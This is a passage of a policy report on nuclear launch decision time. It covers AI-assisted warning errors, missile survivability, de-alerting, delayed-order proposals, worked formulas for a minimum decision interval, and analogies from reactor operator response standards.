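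A twentyfold difference in deaths barely changed the result. Slovic calls this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%. The comparison made people more sensitive to the death toll but also made the smaller strike look moderate.

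The survey tested how people weigh deaths and involved no missile warning or AI, so it supports the claim about judgement much better than the claim about overload. It suggests that a leader who had more time, used all of it and received only true information could still be swayed by how an aide laid out the options.

In a recent case, people had more time and caught an AI's mistake. In spring 2026, an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Both accounts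 rely on a CNN report that cited four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence "entirely false".

Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the error in the intelligence was found only shortly before the planned operation. The report had apparently reached military planning before anyone checked it properly against other evidence. A navy can postpone boarding a ship while analysts look again at its cargo. A president who got a similar summary during a missile alert, perhaps about an adversary's intentions, would have to rely on whatever checking the analysts had already done.

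### From the laboratory to a head of state

Leaders might defer to a machine more or less often than laboratory participants do. A student who follows a faulty flight aid in an experiment loses nothing, while a president has every reason to be careful and has advisers to ask. But a president may also be more tired and less practised than the student, and may have been told that the capital could be destroyed in ten minutes. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people tend to defer to machines than of how often a president would.

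Research on nuclear weapons themselves does not fill the gap. In *People’s Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 studies since the end of the Cold War that met their criteria. They concluded that the field was not yet a mature science and still consisted largely of isolated studies. Much of this research concerns the general public, whose attitudes to nuclear strikes often differ from those of political elites.

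Researchers can sometimes survey politicians. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which members of the British parliament found Russian nuclear threats more credible when a computer would carry them out. The experiment did not test how politicians question a machine's warning, but researchers could use a similar survey to show them a warning and vary how long they had to respond.

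Real leaders also decide in groups, which most of these experiments leave out. The European Leadership Network (2026) ran a workshop in which young military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers took part in a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information, and discussed how group dynamics and machine outputs had shaped their judgement. Such discussions can identify problems but do not measure how many minutes a group needs.

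More time would help a group only if someone used it to disagree. Advisers on the American emergency call might not disagree if, as Blair describes, they speak only when asked. Ten more minutes could make everyone more certain of the machine's assessment if the first person to speak repeats it and nobody has the job of challenging it.

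## Whether a nuclear force can afford to wait

More time to question a warning is of little use to a leader who believes the country will lose its ability to retaliate if it waits. Such a leader has a strong reason to ignore a minimum decision time, and an adversary who shares the belief has a reason to strike first. A minimum is therefore credible only if enough weapons, someone authorized to order their use, and a way to send the order would all survive the wait.

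A short minimum decision time may end before the first warheads land, but a state that adopts a long one has to be able to ride out the attack, because the warheads will land before the time is up.

### What would be left

Waiting is riskiest for missiles in silos, because an adversary knows where they are and they cannot be moved. It adds almost no risk for missile submarines on patrol. In their 2019 study of decision time, which Congress ordered, Chambers and colleagues described American submarines at sea as highly survivable and saw no credible threat to them. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it is false, but only if they are already loaded and on alert, and the United States does not keep them that way in peacetime.

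Mobile launchers fall in between. A launcher on a forest road is hard to find, but one in its garage is as easy to target as a silo. Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrison in peacetime, so they would have to disperse them before an attack to protect them, probably during a crisis and in view of the other side's satellites.

*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2012 study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives estimates for a rough comparison. The first and last rows of the table are UNIDIR's figures. The middle row is the sum of the silo warheads that UNIDIR expected to survive an attack and the warheads on submarines already on alert at sea.

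| Warheads available for retaliation, 2012 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| All alert forces launch before impact | About 920 | About 890 |
| Silo missiles ride out the attack, alert submarines survive | About 630 | At most about 170, plus any mobile missiles already in the field |
| Surprise attack while every weapon is off alert | 88 | 37 |

Even the smallest of these numbers is enough for a catastrophe. UNIDIR used Pentagon software to estimate that 37 Russian warheads aimed at American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. Russian planners apparently wanted a bigger reserve. Former Russian officers cited by UNIDIR said the planners assumed that stable deterrence required the ability to hit 150 to 300 urban targets.

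Both arsenals have changed since 2012, and more accurate missiles would destroy more silos. Estimates of how many missiles would survive also differ. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike, far more than UNIDIR's 88. The gap probably comes from different assumptions about Russian accuracy. This gap matters little for the United States, which could retaliate from submarines alone. Russia had more than 85% of its alert warheads on land and perhaps two submarines on alert, so it would give up much more by waiting.

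### Whether anyone could still give the order

Surviving weapons are useless if no order reaches them. The United States has a minimal set of communications links, the "thin line", that should keep working during a nuclear attack. But Chambers and colleagues warn that the wider system, designed for a sudden, massive missile attack, might cope less well with a long conventional war in which an adversary had spent weeks attacking satellites and computer networks. A president who doubted that the links would last might feel pressure to launch early even if every submarine was safe.

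Decapitation means killing a country's leaders or cutting them off from their forces. American law provides a line of succession, so someone always has the legal authority to order a launch. To use that authority, a successor has to be alive, know that the president is dead and be able to reach the forces. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and watched many exercises, expects that getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult if the president died before acting.

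The recent war in Iran suggests that destroying a government from the air is hard. The United States struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. They had unprecedented intelligence about where the leaders were and killed many of them, but the structure of government survived (Bennett, 2026, *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*). This is only modest reassurance about decapitation, because a government can take days to replace its dead, whereas nuclear retaliation might require one authorised person with a working communications link within hours of an attack with nuclear rather than conventional weapons.

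### The study Congress ordered

The House of Representatives originally asked for a study of reducing the role of launch under attack. After a compromise with the Senate, Congress passed a law requesting a broader study of options for giving the president more time. The Pentagon commissioned the study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, where Chambers and colleagues conducted 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises.

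One account divides a nuclear decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the forces. In this account, a president can move back and forth between the first two phases for as long as time allows, and a launch is only one possible result.

They also separate three situations in which a president might want to use nuclear weapons quickly. The most likely is a regional war in which an adversary has already used one, and the president would have hours or days to decide. A president might also want to destroy an adversary's weapons before it can fire them, which could leave minutes or days. The least likely and most dangerous case is launching American missiles before an attack destroys them, which would leave only minutes. A minimum decision time for launches ordered because of a warning would mostly affect this last case. It would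 not stop a president from responding to a confirmed nuclear explosion.

Chambers and colleagues identify four ways to relieve time pressure:

- Increase the time available for gathering information and deliberating.
- Make better use of that time.
- Reduce the perceived need to decide quickly.
- Remove the option of deciding quickly in some or all circumstances.

Better sensors do little for the first of these. Even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. Chambers and colleagues see more promise in watching for signs that an adversary is preparing to launch, a skill they say the United States has let decline since the Cold War. They also want faster ways to assess damage and the adversary's intentions after an attack.

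The easiest remedy they propose is preparation. They recommend a crisis handbook covering each nuclear-armed adversary, conference scripts in language a politician can follow, a visual display to supplement the phone call, and regular exercises for the president's senior advisers. They found that these advisers had generally paid little attention to their role in a nuclear decision since the end of the Cold War.

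To reduce the need to hurry, Chambers and colleagues recommend stronger communications and plans to send more submarines to sea and ready more bombers in a crisis. More non-nuclear weapons able to strike quickly would give a president an alternative. A mobile land-based missile would improve survivability the most, but the Obama administration considered and rejected one, and Chambers and colleagues expected it to be costly and unpopular.

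Chambers and colleagues reject the fourth approach, giving up prompt launch, mainly because they think it would weaken deterrence. A Russian planner who knew that the silos would still be full when the warheads arrived could predict how many American missiles would be left. The possibility of a launch under attack makes that prediction unreliable. It also means that a president with minutes to decide might fire hundreds of weapons. Chambers and colleagues think this unpredictability would discourage Russia from attempting a disarming strike.

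That argument treats the chance that a president will act in haste as part of what deters Russia. A minimum decision time is meant to remove that danger, and this conflict is the central disagreement about whether to have one.

Chambers and colleagues consider the danger from false alarms very small. Officers identified every past false alarm before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the system has gained safeguards since the alarms of 1979 and 1980. They also worry that a president with too little time might fail to act when acting would have helped. But a few alarms that ended well cannot show that the next one will, and Chambers and colleagues themselves call the attack that prompt launch is meant to deter "extremely unlikely". They are weighing two small probabilities that nobody has measured.

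### An order that can be taken back

Three months after that study, Winnefeld proposed a compromise called "decide under attack". A president who was unsure about a warning could order a retaliation that would begin a few hours later. Bombers would take off at once. Submarines and any surviving land-based missiles would fire later, unless the president cancelled the order.

Winnefeld reaches this by considering four outcomes. The warning is either real or false, and the president either launches at once or does not. Launching against a real attack is grim but intended, and holding back after a false warning is a close call. The two disasters are launching because of a false warning and failing to respond to a real attack. With a delayed order, a president could cancel the launch if no warheads landed, and an attacker could not prevent retaliation by killing the president.

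The plan's one admitted weakness is that retaliation would go ahead if the president gave the delayed order in response to a false warning and nobody could cancel it. Winnefeld thinks this could happen only if the whole command system were lost in peacetime or the president were incapacitated with no successor at hand, and considers the odds minuscule.

That estimate assumes that the failures are unrelated. Falcone and colleagues, who later argued for the same posture, describe how an adversary could cause them together by faking an attack on several warning systems, waiting for the president's order and then disrupting communications. They reply that an undamaged country would have hours and many other ways to send a cancellation. That reply is reasonable, but the cancellation would have to reach every submarine that had received the order. A president might also be more willing to give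 an order that seemed reversible.

Falcone and colleagues emphasize machine learning more than Winnefeld does. A warning system correctly reports "no attack" almost all the time, so operators can come to believe it is more accurate than it is. A model trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles might be wrong about a new North Korean one. With a delayed order, a president could wait for other sensors, or for the first explosion, to show whether the model was right.

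Winnefeld's "decide under attack" policy would let a president who felt certain launch immediately, so it does not set a minimum decision time. A president can be certain and wrong, especially when a machine reports 99% confidence, and a minimum would apply in that case too. If no further word comes after a delayed launch order, the weapons fire, whereas under a minimum decision time they stay where they are until someone gives an order.

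Winnefeld's plan keeps the silo missiles, both for immediate launch and as insurance against a technical fault in the other weapons.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means taking physical or procedural steps that lengthen the time needed to launch. Removing warheads from missiles is the most drastic step. Andreasen wants the United States to work with other nuclear states, starting with Russia, towards taking all nuclear weapons off prompt launch within a decade, giving priority to missiles in silos.

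There are many precedents for keeping nuclear forces at lower readiness. In 1991 the United States took its bombers off alert, and the Soviet Union did the same. By 2002 NATO measured the readiness of its nuclear-capable aircraft in months instead of minutes. Since 1998 Britain has normally kept its submarine on patrol at several days' notice to fire. Britain has far fewer weapons than Russia or the United States, so its policy is good evidence that a state can safely wait if it trusts one submarine to stay hidden. But Britain refused to store the warheads ashore, partly because a crisis might then force its leaders into earlier and hastier decisions.

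American officials have made a similar objection for decades. If both sides take missiles off alert, each will want to put them back on alert in a crisis, and whichever expects to finish first may be tempted to attack. A Hudson Institute paper describes the fear that de-alerting would shorten decision time, because leaders would have to take provocative steps earlier. Chambers and colleagues add that crews who no longer trained for a daily mission would become less proficient and might make mistakes when the missiles went back on alert.

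Colin Powell's record shows that the objection need not be decisive. As America's top military officer, he warned in a letter that reloading nuclear weapons onto ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later, he had the weapons removed from the surface fleet anyway.

Opponents of the objection point out that the race to re-alert already exists. In a crisis today, the United States would send more submarines to sea and load its bombers. A chapter in *Reykjavik Revisited* (Hoover Press) calls current forces "prone to break-neck re-alerting". This is true, but de-alerted silo missiles could still make the race worse if they also had to be re-alerted.

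UNIDIR also argues that winning the race would not be worth much. Its example has two countries, each with ten silo missiles carrying ten warheads apiece. One side finishes first and attacks with a 95% chance of destroying each enemy missile. The chance of destroying all ten is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So there is a 40% chance that at least one missile survives and can hit ten cities. That should deter a leader choosing between an attack and peace, but it may not deter one who is convinced that the other side is about to strike. Chambers and colleagues think this conviction might lead Russia to attempt a disarming strike late in a war that was already nuclear.

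Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”*, argues that a country has no reason to put its silo missiles back on alert in a crisis if submarines provide its deterrent and it has given up launching on warning. Those missiles would then play no part in a race to re-alert, unless a president changed the policy during a crisis.

How de-alerting affects a leader's decision time depends on whether the leader insists on launching before incoming missiles land. Missiles that take longer to launch leave less time to decide whether to launch under attack. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that land-based missiles give a president the most time to consider options because they are prompt. He is right about a president who insists on launching before impact. But if de-alerting adds hours, launching before impact becomes impossible, and the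 leader no longer has to decide by then.

A floor could avoid much of the re-alerting problem because it restricts the launch order but leaves the missiles ready, so nobody would have to reattach warheads in a crisis. But a president could suspend a floor in a moment, perhaps without anyone abroad noticing, while a missile without its warhead stays unusable for hours or days.

### The case for a faster response

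Some strategists think the way to deal with short warning times is to respond faster. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, argue that new kinds of weapons, and larger numbers of them, are shortening the time the United States has to detect an attack, decide and respond. They want AI in the warning and command system, with an automated response available if the president chooses it.

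Under their proposal, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each one. The system would store these choices and have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and show the president the stored response closest to the attack in progress. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match them to a stored response and authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary.

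There are good reasons for the peacetime part of the plan. Presidents do not take part in the exercises that train everyone else, and a choice made over several hours with advisers is likely to be better than one made in minutes by someone who has never practised. Chambers and colleagues likewise suggest finding out in advance which responses a president would consider. This would use none of the missile's flight time, and it would work equally well for a state with a minimum decision time.

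Automatic mode might also deter an attack, because an adversary could not hope to prevent retaliation by confusing or killing the president. In a survey by Schwartz and Horowitz, British members of parliament found nuclear threats more credible when a computer would carry them out, which gives this some support.

But a president who decides in advance how to respond to an attack still can't know whether a future warning will be true. In automatic mode, software would make that judgment during the few minutes when people most need to check it. Lowther and McGiffin would require several algorithms of different designs to agree, and would bring in a person if they did not. Like the multi-model rule that Shaw and colleagues propose, this would not catch false data that reached every algorithm, as the training data of November 1979 would have.

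Lowther and McGiffin compare their proposed American system to Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand". By their description, Perimeter treats a loss of contact with Soviet leaders as a sign that an American strike has killed them, and then launches missiles that transmit firing codes to the nuclear forces. It gave the leaders the confidence to wait out a first strike, because retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter could therefore give a leader more time, while Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to the detection of incoming weapons and leave no time.

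A state could in principle combine a minimum decision time after a warning with guaranteed retaliation once nuclear explosions were confirmed. That would protect against decapitation without relying on the early-warning system, but if a machine used loss of contact to detect the government's destruction, a broken communications link could produce a false positive.

American policy does not seem to be moving towards fewer nuclear options. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, testified that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options. More options need not mean faster ones, and some might give a president alternatives to a massive launch. But officials who want more options are unlikely to welcome a rule that removes one. A War on the Rocks commentary goes further and treats proposals to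 lower readiness as a step towards total nuclear disarmament.

### States with less to fall back on

A minimum decision time that suited the United States might be unacceptable to Russia, which depends more on land-based missiles. Andreasen notes Russia's concern that an agreement covering only land-based missiles would leave the United States with an advantage at sea, and suggests that both countries keep their missile submarines farther from their targets.

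China used to accept a long wait before launching. In 2012 UNIDIR estimated that China kept its warheads apart from their missiles and had none on alert. Its newer silos and warning satellites are moving it toward being able to launch under attack. A state that has just paid for that ability may be reluctant to give it up, although China's earlier posture suggests that it did not always consider the ability essential.

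India and Pakistan would give up much less by waiting. Their missiles can arrive before either prime minister hears of the launch, so neither country can count on launching under attack. UNIDIR estimated that in 2012 both stored warheads separately from deployed missiles. Their risk from waiting depends almost entirely on how well they hide and disperse their weapons, and a minimum decision time of five minutes or fifty would make little difference to it.

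Short flight times may also tempt a leader to strike first, if the leader knows that any warning will come too late. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first, including a belief that an attack is coming and a fear of losing the weapons otherwise. A minimum decision time for launches ordered on a warning would not prevent such a strike, and it could increase the temptation in a state with vulnerable forces. Hidden or mobile weapons would reduce the temptation more than any minimum decision time.

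North Korea has perhaps the strongest reasons to refuse to wait. It has a small arsenal, one decision-maker and adversaries who openly threaten to end the regime if it uses nuclear weapons. According to Bennett, a 2022 law says that its nuclear weapons will launch automatically if an attack endangers command and control. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that a revised constitution, which the government put online in November 2026, strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces. The law probably exists to deter a decapitation strike by ensuring that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. But requiring only that command and control be endangered sets a dangerously low threshold, because a false alarm could appear to meet it. A promise to retaliate after Kim's confirmed death would deter the same attack and leave time to find out whether it had happened.

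### An attack timed to fit inside the floor

An adversary who knew the minimum decision time could try to land its warheads before that time ran out. The closest official concern is about de-alerting, or taking missiles off alert. The Pentagon's 2010 review of nuclear policy concluded that doing so could give an adversary an incentive to attack before the missiles were back on alert.

Blair's schedule shows how much extra time a floor would give such an attacker. Suppose the United States adopts a ten-minute floor, counted from the call to the president, and the call gets through at minute 4. The president could not give the order until minute 14, and the last silo missile would leave at minute 24. Without a floor, a president who decided as soon as the briefing ended, at minute 10, could launch the last missile by minute 20. The floor would expose part of the silo force to attacks with flight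 times of 20 to 24 minutes. If the call came at minute 9, just before the briefing, the last missile would not leave until minute 29 under the floor. Attacks with flight times under 20 minutes would catch some of the missiles in their silos with or without a floor.

The attacker would gain little by destroying the silos alone. UNIDIR estimated that Russia would have needed 943 warheads for a strike on American nuclear forces in 2012, slightly more than it had on alert. The strike would have destroyed about 360 silo missiles, nearly all with a single warhead, and American submarines could still have retaliated. A minimum decision time much longer than the missile's flight would mean losing the whole silo force in such a strike, but it would not make the exchange any better for Russia.

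The president is a more tempting target. A few missiles fired from close to the coast could kill a president who was still waiting for the floor to end, and the attacker might hope that no successor would give an order. A state could remove much of that hope by preparing successors to act once the floor had passed. A delayed order like the one Winnefeld proposes would do the same, if the rules allowed the president to give it during the wait.

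Keeping the length of the floor secret would make an attack harder to time, but it would not reassure other states, and Chambers and colleagues warn that adversaries might well learn of a secret change in policy. Even a public floor would leave an attacker unsure whether the country's leaders would obey it. The floor protects against false alarms if they do, but how much it weakens deterrence depends on whether an adversary expects them to. An attacker that relied on the floor would be risking its own cities on the assumption that a president with hundreds of missiles on the way would follow a rule written in peacetime.

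During the minimum decision time, bombers could take off, the president could move to safety and submarine crews could prepare to fire. These steps would make waiting less risky, but an adversary who saw them could mistake them for preparations to attack.

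## How a minimum interval could be defined

A ten-minute minimum could give a leader ten minutes to question a warning or none at all, depending on when the clock starts and who gets to use the time. A state would have to settle both points in advance. It would also have to decide what to do about a missile that will land before anyone can finish checking the warning.

The minimum interval would apply only to orders to launch on warning, not to retaliation after confirmed nuclear explosions. Chambers and colleagues point out that a president can always decide not to use nuclear weapons. The president could still make that decision within seconds, however long the minimum interval was.

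Planners can work out whether a floor fits into a missile's flight with three formulas:

Time available = flight time − detection − notification − order and launch

Time required = checking time at a stated reliability + briefing and deliberation

Margin = time available − time required

The minimum interval should be at least as long as the time a person needs to decide. A state that set it equal to the time available would be assuming that this was enough.

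### A worked example

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Detection and the first report take 3 minutes, notifying the leader takes 4, and sending the order and launching take 5. These figures are assumed, though they are close to published estimates. The time available is:

30 − 3 − 4 − 5 = 18 minutes

The leader hears of the warning at minute 7 and has to decide by minute 25.

The time required depends on what share of false alarms the checks should catch. If clearing times follow the exponential pattern used to model past alarms, with an average of four minutes, the time needed to clear a share *p* of false alarms is:

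Checking time = −4 × ln(1 − *p*)

Clearing 95% of false alarms takes 12.0 minutes, and clearing 99% takes 18.4. Briefing and deliberation add five minutes, bringing the totals to 17.0 and 23.4 minutes. This flight therefore leaves 1.0 minute to spare at 95% but is 5.4 minutes too short at 99%. At most, about 96% of false alarms can be cleared in the time available.

Small changes in the assumptions can turn a positive margin into a negative one:

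| Assumptions | Time available | Margin at 95% | Margin at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute flight, as above | 18 | +1.0 | −5.4 |
| Order and launch take 10 minutes, not 5 | 13 | −4.0 | −10.4 |
| Detection and first report take 1 minute, not 3 | 20 | +3.0 | −3.4 |
| Alarms take 2 minutes to clear on average, not 4 | 18 | +7.0 | +3.8 |
| Average still 4 minutes, but a fifth of alarms are hard and average 12 | 18 | −3.7 | −22.9 |
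| 20-minute flight | 8 | −9.0 | −15.4 |
| 12-minute flight | 0 | −17.0 | −23.4 |

On Blair's schedule, only the first land-based missiles leave their silos within five minutes, and launching all of them takes ten. A state that insisted on launching its whole silo force would therefore have a negative margin even at 95%.

A 99% standard would become feasible if AI helped officers clear alarms twice as fast, but not if it instead cut two minutes from detection. The gain from faster clearing would disappear if the hard alarms still took as long to clear as before, since those alarms largely determine the 99% figure. The five minutes for briefing and deliberation is also a guess, because nobody has measured how long a leader needs.

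The 20-minute flight in the table is plausible. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, analyse weapons that enter a low orbit and come down on their targets before completing a full circuit. They estimate that such an attack on the United States would leave about 10 minutes between alerting the president and impact, compared with about 20 for an ordinary long-range missile. With a 12-minute flight, the leader would have time only to give the order immediately.

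A warning that survives all this checking could still be false. Suppose an alarm starts with a 1% chance of being real, and the checks never dismiss a real attack. If the checks haven't dismissed the alarm after 12 minutes, the chance that it is real has risen to only about 17%. It reaches about 50% after 18.4 minutes and 91% after 27.6 minutes, which is almost the missile's whole flight. A truly independent radar report could raise the chance to 91% as soon as it arrived. This is a good reason to define the minimum interval partly by what evidence has come in.

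### When the clock starts and whose time it protects

The clock could start at the first satellite detection, at the first assessment that the missile is a threat, at the call to the leader or at the end of the leader's briefing. The table shows how each choice would affect a 12-minute floor in the 30-minute example, if the satellite detects the missile at minute 1 and the briefing takes a minute.

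| Clock starts at | Starting minute | Floor ends at minute | Time the leader gets before the floor ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite detection | 1 | 13 | 6 minutes |
| First threat assessment | 3 | 15 | 8 minutes |
| Call to the leader | 7 | 19 | 12 minutes |
| End of the briefing | 8 | 20 | 13 minutes, 12 of them after the briefing |

If the call took five minutes longer to get through, a leader would have only one minute to decide if the clock started at detection, and three if it started at the assessment. Only a clock that starts at the call or later guarantees the leader any time to decide.

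Starting the floor at an AI's assessment could also leave the leader with less protected time as software gets faster. If new software classified the missile at minute 1 instead of minute 3, the floor would end two minutes sooner, but the call might not come any sooner.

Wright and Fetter also consider an orbital weapon disguised as a satellite, which would give only a few minutes' warning once it began its descent. Satellites would detect the launch, but analysts would have no reason to think it was an attack. A minimum interval that started when the launch was detected could end while everyone still believed the rocket was carrying a satellite.

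Starting the interval when officials call the leader gives them a reason to call early, perhaps before anyone has examined the alert. It also leaves the analysts' time unprotected. A single 12-minute minimum for checking and deliberation cannot protect both groups, since analysts who used 11 minutes would leave the leader with one. A state could instead set one minimum for checking and another for the leader's deliberation after the analysts report.

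Analysts can start checking while officials are still trying to reach the leader. In the worked example, checking takes 12.0 or 18.4 minutes and starts only at minute 7. Starting at minute 3 would raise the margin to +5.0 minutes at 95% and −1.4 minutes at 99%.

But this improvement comes from including alarms that clear before they reach the leader. With an average clearing time of four minutes, 63% of false alarms would clear during the four minutes of notification. When 95% of all false alarms had cleared, about one in seven of those that reached the leader would still be unresolved. Clearing 95% of the alarms that reach the leader would take 12 minutes from the start of the call, the figure in the original example. A floor meant to protect leaders should be based only on the alarms that reach them.

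The end of the minimum interval also needs a definition. A state could bar the leader from giving a launch order until the time is up, or let the leader give it at once but make the crews wait before carrying it out. Barring the order is safer if communications fail, because the weapons are then not launched. If the crews already have an order, someone has to reach them to cancel it.

The definition would also need to specify whether new alerts restart the clock. In June 1980, false missiles kept appearing on American displays after officers had recognised the error. If every new report restarted the clock, a stream of them could prevent a launch indefinitely, and an attacker might try to produce one. If no report restarted it, the minimum interval could end just after important new data arrived. One compromise would be to restart the clock only for reports that contradict the assessment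 the leader has already heard.

### A number, a percentile or a list of checks

The simplest minimum interval is a fixed number of minutes. It is easy to remember, and an observer of an exercise can tell whether people kept to it. But it would be the same whether officers needed one minute to explain an alarm or more than twenty.

A state could base the minimum interval on evidence from past false alarms. For example, it could set the interval at the time within which 95% of them had been resolved, and update it as records accumulated. Deciding which alarms to count would be difficult.

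With the mix of easy and hard alarms in the table of assumptions, 95% of alarms are cleared within 16.7 minutes. If the warning centre logged many more trivial alarms, so that only 5% were hard, the figure would fall to 7.4 minutes, although nobody would be working faster. If AI filtered out all the easy alarms, the figure would rise to 35.9 minutes, longer than the missile's flight. Counting only serious alarms would avoid most of this distortion, but they are too rare to give a reliable percentile.

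The minimum interval could be defined by a list of checks instead of a fixed length of time. The leader could order a launch only after, for example, an officer had examined the raw satellite data, a radar had confirmed the missile's track and a second command post had compared its displays. Falcone and colleagues have a similar aim for their delayed order, which they describe as moving the decision from "time-constrained to proof-based".

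The United States may already have a rule of this kind. According to Wright and Fetter, current doctrine allows it to launch its silo missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. The Defense Department's account is less strict.

If that rule binds the president, the minimum wait depends on the attacker's choice of weapon. Wright and Fetter put radar confirmation at about minute 10 for an ordinary long-range missile and minute 15 for an orbital weapon that arrives at minute 20. If the order and launch take five minutes, the president would have 15 minutes to decide after radar confirmation in the first case and none in the second. They still think an attacker could not be confident of preventing retaliation, partly because the president or successors could move to aircraft or bunkers that would survive.

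A list of checks also needs a rule for any check that nobody can complete. If a check counts as failed when the radar it relies on is broken, an attacker could block a launch on warning by disabling the radar. If it counts as passed, the safeguard is lost when part of the warning system has failed, which is when a false alarm may be most likely. A state that could still retaliate after an attack has good reason to count the check as failed.

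The most robust minimum interval would probably combine a list of required checks with a fixed minimum time, so that the leader could order a launch only after people had finished the checks and the time had passed. The list would prevent people from letting the time pass without doing the checks, and the minimum time would make it harder to rush through them.

### What to do when the margin is negative

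The easiest way to remove a negative margin is to lower the reliability standard. In the 30-minute example, if a state accepted clearing 95% of false alarms instead of 99%, the margin would become positive even though the time available had not changed. To prevent this, a state should choose its reliability level before calculating the time available.

A strict floor prohibits launching on a warning when the margin is negative, so the state can retaliate only after an attack hits. In the example at 99%, this rule would prohibit launching on a warning of a 30-minute missile as well as a 12-minute one. How much the state would lose by following the rule depends on whether enough weapons, a leader and a way to send the order would survive.

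Winnefeld described two disasters for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), and a strict floor addresses only one of them, a launch based on a false warning. Winnefeld's delayed order is meant to address both. It could be compatible with a floor if the delay lasted until people had finished the checks or confirmed explosions. Some states might prefer a delayed order to a plain prohibition, despite the danger that a cancellation would not get through.

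A waiver would let someone shorten the minimum interval in an emergency. Because a nuclear warning always looks like an emergency, a waiver based on urgency would apply in nearly every case the interval was meant to cover. A president who could grant the waiver alone would be free to ignore the interval.

A narrower waiver would require both evidence, such as independent confirmation of a large attack by satellite and radar, and a second official's agreement. The apparent size of the attack should not be enough by itself, since the false alarm of November 1979 also showed a large attack. Requiring a second official to agree would be a major change for the United States, where nobody can overrule a president's launch order.

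Pre-delegation means giving commanders, or a machine, advance authority to launch under certain conditions, as in the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose. This removes the wait for the leader, but it doesn't give anyone enough time to check the warning.

With a 12-minute flight, a commander already on duty would save the four minutes of notification and have four minutes to act, but clearing 95% of false alarms would still take 12 minutes. With a 20-minute flight, the commander could only just finish those checks by minute 15 and would have to launch without deliberating. Pre-delegating authority to launch on a warning therefore gives up the leader's judgement and, for the shortest flights, most of the checking. Authority that passes to a successor only after confirmed explosions avoids this problem, because the successor would not be acting on a warning.

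### Human response times in other fields

Engineers and regulators have already set minimum times for people to respond to machines, but for different purposes.

The best-developed example comes from nuclear power. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, set minimum times that a reactor's design had to give operators to respond to an accident. If the design gave them less time, engineers could not rely on the operators in the safety analysis and had to automate the action or change the design.

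*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports that operators get 5 minutes to diagnose events expected at least once in ten years of a reactor's operation, 10 minutes for events expected between once in ten and once in 100 years, and 20 minutes for rarer accidents. They then get 1, 3 or 5 minutes, respectively, to act, plus a minute for each manipulation, such as closing a valve. For a single manipulation, the totals are 7, 14 and 26 minutes. These times are set at the 95% level, based on measurements of crews in simulators.

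The method has two features worth copying. It gives people more time for rarer events, which they have had less chance to practise, and it uses the slow end of measured performance instead of the average. Its specific times do not apply to nuclear warning, where a crew may be facing deliberate deception and a leader may have barely practised. Reactor crews, by contrast, train on simulators of their own plant and diagnose a physical process through its instruments.

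When reactor operators would have too little time to act, automating the emergency cooling usually makes the plant safer. That remedy does not transfer to nuclear launch either, because automating a launch would remove the human judgement that a minimum decision time is meant to protect.

The *Time Response Design Criteria* were not meant to govern how long operators actually take in an emergency. Their replacement, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in 2024, covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating and tracking the time that particular actions need. A state could similarly derive a minimum interval from its own warning procedures instead of borrowing a number.

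Regulators did not always think a fixed time was necessary. In 1978 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission began considering whether to require criteria for operator response times. According to its *Item B-17*, it closed the question without new requirements after concluding that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. Its early analysis assumed that trained operators would fail 1 time in 100 under high short-term stress and 1 time in 1,000 under less stress. This tenfold difference was assumed rather than measured, but it shows how much the regulator thought time pressure could matter.

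Guidance on reactor fires offers a better model for calculating a margin. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that completes an action in time on one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

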